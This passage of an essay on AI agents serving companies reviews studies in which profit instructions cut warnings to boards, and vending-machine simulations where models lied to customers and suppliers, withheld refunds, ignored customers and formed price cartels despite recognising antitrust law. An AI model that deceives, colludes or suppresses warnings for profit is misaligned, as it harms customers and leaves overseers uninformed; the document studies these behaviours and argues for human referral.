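The eight models worked under three versions of the instructions. One contained only the company's policies. Another added that the model's "primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability", with a warning against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones. The third kept both and added that reports to the board disrupt the business and that missed hazards can be expensive. Each model read each document 50 times under each version, for a total of 3,600 trials.

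The models recommended telling the board in 74.4 percent of trials without the profit objective and 60.5 percent with it, or about 167 fewer warnings in 1,200 trials. The version that spelled out the costs on both sides produced a smaller fall, to 66.0 percent. The basic profit objective also made judgments that dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more common.

More than 99 percent of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the danger, with or without the profit objective, but the models used the idea of profit differently. Without the objective, 56.0 percent of the reasoning cited financial grounds for raising the matter, for example that an investigation is cheaper than a lawsuit. With the objective, this fell to 46.1 percent, while financial arguments for dismissing the matter rose from 24.2 to 36.1 percent. Written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer,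 but the finding that warnings fell doesn't depend on that reasoning.

The documents were ambiguous, so nobody can say that a model was wrong to stay silent in any particular trial. But the company's policies called for telling the board about safety trends that might foreshadow a serious incident, and the sentence about profit did not override them. A sensible employee would not read a general statement of purpose as permission to ignore a specific instruction. The models also rated the same hazards as less severe when they had the profit objective. This is harder to defend, because the danger to a worker doesn't depend on what the company wants. So acknowledges, however, that the rating did not separate harm to people from harm to the business.

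A follow-up with four of the models removed the warning about reporting too much or too little and varied only the objective. It measured how often models dismissed the risk, not how often they recommended telling the board.

| Objective in the instructions | Change in risk-dismissing judgments |
|---|---|
| Maximize efficiency | +9.7 points |
| Maximize growth | +9.7 |
| Maximize profit | +8.3 |
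| Sound business judgment | +7.2 |
| Serve stakeholders | +6.4 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

According to So, the last row shows that the direction of the objective causes the shift. That may be right, but the table also fits another explanation. A safety objective ought to make models more cautious than no objective, and this one did not. Perhaps almost any stated objective makes models more likely to settle a matter themselves, and the safety wording only cancelled that tendency. The result for stakeholders also suggests this, because it is close to the result for profit, although it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Testing an irrelevant objective, such as writing clearly, would help to separate the two explanations.

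The effect also varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed risks 20.7 points more often under the profit objective, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 hardly changed. In a small further test, the effect on o4-mini shrank to about 3 points when it reasoned for longer. Companies can now choose much stronger models, so the 13.9-point figure does not predict how any of them would behave. It is still good evidence that an ordinary sentence about profit can change what a board is told, and a reason to run the same test before giving an agent such a sentence.

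### A year of selling drinks

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has tested what agents do when their only task is to make a profit. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model runs a vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, answers customers and bargains with suppliers, some of them hostile. Its instructions include the sentence "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance", and the balance is measured at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that the published score is an average of five runs. In a separate version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

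Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in the solo test with an average of $8,017.59. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* recounts that it did so partly by falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund and by deceiving suppliers about its past purchases. Its successor, Opus 4.7, invented quotes from rival suppliers when bargaining and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested for faulty goods. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and refunded every customer. It still made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena, though Andon Labs found that it too had joined price cartels.

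Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, joined fewer cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deception, but also earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the model after that, Claude Fable 5, as a step back towards the earlier models. Andon Labs' explanation is that models misbehave if their training rewards it, but appear not to want to think of themselves as bad, so they rationalize what they do.

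TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 raised the solo record to $11,181.87 in July 2026, a figure that some press reports mistakenly give as a competition result. In the Arena, where agents compete, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had about $3,200. The agents knew that their rivals were AI models but not which ones, because they competed under human pseudonyms.

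Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). If both totals cover the same six runs, refunds cost GPT-5.6 Sol, the winner, about $109 a run, or 1.5 percent of its final balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. It also recognized at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar schemes.

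The agents could email management to report misconduct. Every message received the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody intervened.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved well towards customers but not towards its rivals. According to a TechCrunch passage quoted in Reece (2026), all the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose customers wanted 300 bottles and always bought the cheapest. Three sellers who kept to the agreement would each earn 100 × $0.65, or $65. By charging a cent less, Sol could sell all 300 and earn 300 × $0.64, or $192.

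Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts show that the models were unreliable partners, but they are a poor measure of harm to the public. The offence under cartel law is agreeing to fix prices, and a seller who breaks the agreement lowers the price that customers pay. A model that kept to a cartel for a year would have broken no truces but would have cost customers far more.

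The results may not predict how the same models would run a real shop. "Whatever it takes" could be read as permission for ruthless play, and a simulation has no real customers to cheat. People who never lie in business happily bluff at cards. But the owner of a real business might write the same sentence without meaning to authorize fraud, and under agency law an agent should follow what it can reasonably understand the owner to mean. GPT-5.5 paid its refunds under the same kind of instruction, so the wording did not require withholding them.

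The profits are weaker evidence than they look, because the models differ in skill as well as conduct. GPT-5.5 may have beaten Opus 4.7 because it was better at ordering stock, and it might have earned even more by ignoring its customers. Its win still shows that a model can pay refunds and come first. To measure how much profit honesty costs, Andon Labs could run the same model many times and, in half the runs, add an instruction to pay valid refunds and tell suppliers the truth.

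### What models assume when nobody tells them

An agent with no stated objective still has tendencies from its training. Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility*, gave five models a questionnaire used to study people's views on business ethics. Each model answered it 100 times, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 9 (strong agreement). The table gives the average answers to two of the questionnaire's statements.

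| Model | "If the stockholders are unhappy, nothing else matters" | Being ethical and responsible is the most important thing a firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.81 | 6.82 |
| GPT-4o | 2.69 | 7.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.86 | 7.03 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.96 | 8.69 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 7.43 | 9.00 |

The models differ widely on the statement about stockholders, which suggests that a company could change its default objective by changing its software supplier. But LLaMA agreed most strongly both that nothing matters except the stockholders and that ethics matters most. These views contradict each other, so its scores may reflect a tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. The models' answers were also too inconsistent for Ontrup and colleagues to combine related questions into a single score, as they would for people, so they relied on individual statements.

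The answers changed considerably when Ontrup and colleagues told the models to answer as employees of companies with different cultures. In a competitive, results-driven company, for example, the models were less likely to agree that responsibility and profit are compatible. A few sentences about the company can therefore outweigh a model's default answers. This is useful to a company that chooses those sentences deliberately, but there is a risk that somebody will copy them from a recruitment brochure.

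The models were also answering questions rather than placing orders, so a model whose answers oppose putting stockholders first may still buy the cheap solvent if its instructions mention only price.

An agent inside a company will usually hear from several people who want different things. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) had five models play a chief executive who had to move money between parts of a business. The finance, technology, operations and marketing chiefs each gave different advice based on private information. The models usually produced plans that respected the spending limits, but some followed a single adviser instead of weighing all four. All five models were small or older, and each tried the 13 scenarios only once. An agent that adopts the finance chief's priorities may appear to serve the company while serving only the finance department.

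### Three rules for when instructions run out

The simplest rule would be to maximize the company's long-run value within the law. This is close to the default that American law sets for directors, and the agent can use it to rank the solvents without weighing harm to a river against dividends for shareholders. Owners can also check the result, at least roughly, against the accounts.

The main objection is that an agent following the rule makes a choice that the law leaves to directors, thousands of times, without their noticing. A board might well have preferred the clean solvent and could lawfully have chosen it. The experiments also suggest that an instruction to pursue profit may reduce the number of warnings that reach the board, and that a model may break a law it has correctly identified.

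Supporters can reply that the instruction should include explicit limits. TechRepublic recommends several, including no false claims to suppliers, no price coordination with competitors and no refusal of valid refunds. It also cites a test in which a clear instruction not to coerce other agents reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. Specific limits seem more promising than a general reminder, because adding safety to the profit objective made little difference in So's follow-up. They work well against lies and unpaid refunds but do not help with the solvent, because no list of forbidden acts would include a lawful purchase that the board would merely have regretted.

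Under another rule, the agent would infer what the owners or the board would want. Under agency law, human agents are already expected to do this in small matters. An assistant who had to ask which courier to use, or a purchasing agent that had to ask about every brand of printer paper, would be of little use.

On larger matters, the agent may have very little evidence of what the company wants. Shareholders may disagree so much that their majority preferences are circular, and the board may never have discussed the issue. The agent would then rely on habits from its training, which differ from one model to another. It could also favour the inference that makes its own task easier, such as assuming that the board wants the lowest price because that lets it finish an order at once.

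Defenders of inference can answer that companies leave more evidence than this suggests. An agent can read the charter, board minutes, supplier policies and ten years of purchases faster than any new employee could. If the company has twice paid extra to keep the river clean, the agent has good reason to expect it to do so again. The agent could also cite the record it relied on so that a manager could check the inference. This answer is convincing when such records exist and agree. When they are missing or conflict, an agent that presents its guess as the company's wish misleads its principal about who made the decision.

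Under the remaining rule, the agent treats the company's aim as unsettled and refers important trade-offs to someone with authority to decide them. In the solvent case, the agent would report that the clean solvent costs 50 more, that the cheap one would do about 60 of damage downstream, and that it has found no policy covering the choice. Meanwhile, it could order a month's supply from the present supplier, so that production continues and the board can still choose either solvent for the rest of the year.

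People who run businesses will object that they bought the agent to save time. The models in So's experiment recommended telling the board about borderline matters in almost three-quarters of trials, even without a profit objective. A board that received that many reports would soon stop reading them, and the reports would then be no better than the automatic reply in the vending machine test.

Asking need not take much of managers' time, because the agent should refer only the decisions that merit it. Suppose a question takes up time worth 2 points, and the agent estimates an 80 percent chance that the board would choose the cheap solvent. If the board would instead give full weight to the damage, buying the cheap solvent scores 90 instead of 100, a loss of 10. The expected loss from not asking is 0.2 × 10, or 2, so asking is only just worthwhile. For an order ten times as large, the expected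 loss is 20 and the agent should certainly ask. For an order a tenth of the size, the expected loss is 0.2 and the agent should follow its best guess.

The weak point in this calculation is the agent's 80 percent confidence. An agent that was wrongly 99 percent sure of the board's view would calculate an expected loss of only 0.1 and would not consult the board. Boards would therefore do better to set a threshold that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. For example, a board could require a referral whenever the estimated damage to outsiders from the cheaper option exceeds 20. Someone other than the agent should check a sample of these estimates, since an agent that wrongly put the damage at 15 would not have to refer the decision.

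The agent should take the question to the most junior person with authority to answer it. If the purchasing manager's job includes choosing between suppliers on environmental grounds, she can decide about the solvent herself. If it doesn't, her answer would be a guess, like the agent's. A question about what the company owes the town should go to the board as a body, because asking the directors separately may produce a different answer from the board's own procedure.

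Some managers will also dislike referrals because they leave a record. DuPont's internal documents later helped to show what its managers had known about the pollution. A manager might prefer an agent that quietly bought the cheap solvent and never put the figure of 60 in writing. But that preference serves the manager more than the company, because shareholders and directors can hardly judge a trade-off they never learn about.

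Referral is the best of the three rules for large, lawful trade-offs that no policy covers. The agent doesn't need to know which view of the company is correct, because referral leaves the choice with the people who have the right to make it. Inference is better for small orders, where asking would cost more than a mistake. A board that wants its agent to maximize long-run value can say so, and the agent should then buy the cheap solvent without asking again, unless the order breaks one of the limits or the facts change.

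Each answer can become a standing instruction, so the number of referrals should fall over time. The agent may also keep following an instruction after the people who gave it have left, which human staff rarely do as reliably. Suppose a board tells the agent to count damage to the river in full, and ten years later every director has left. The new directors would each give the damage half that weight, but none of them knows about the instruction, and the agent still orders the clean solvent every January. By the test applied earlier to the brewery, the company would have an objective of its own, maintained by software. If the directors do not want the company to acquire objectives in this way, they can give each standing instruction an expiry date and have the agent ask the board to renew it.
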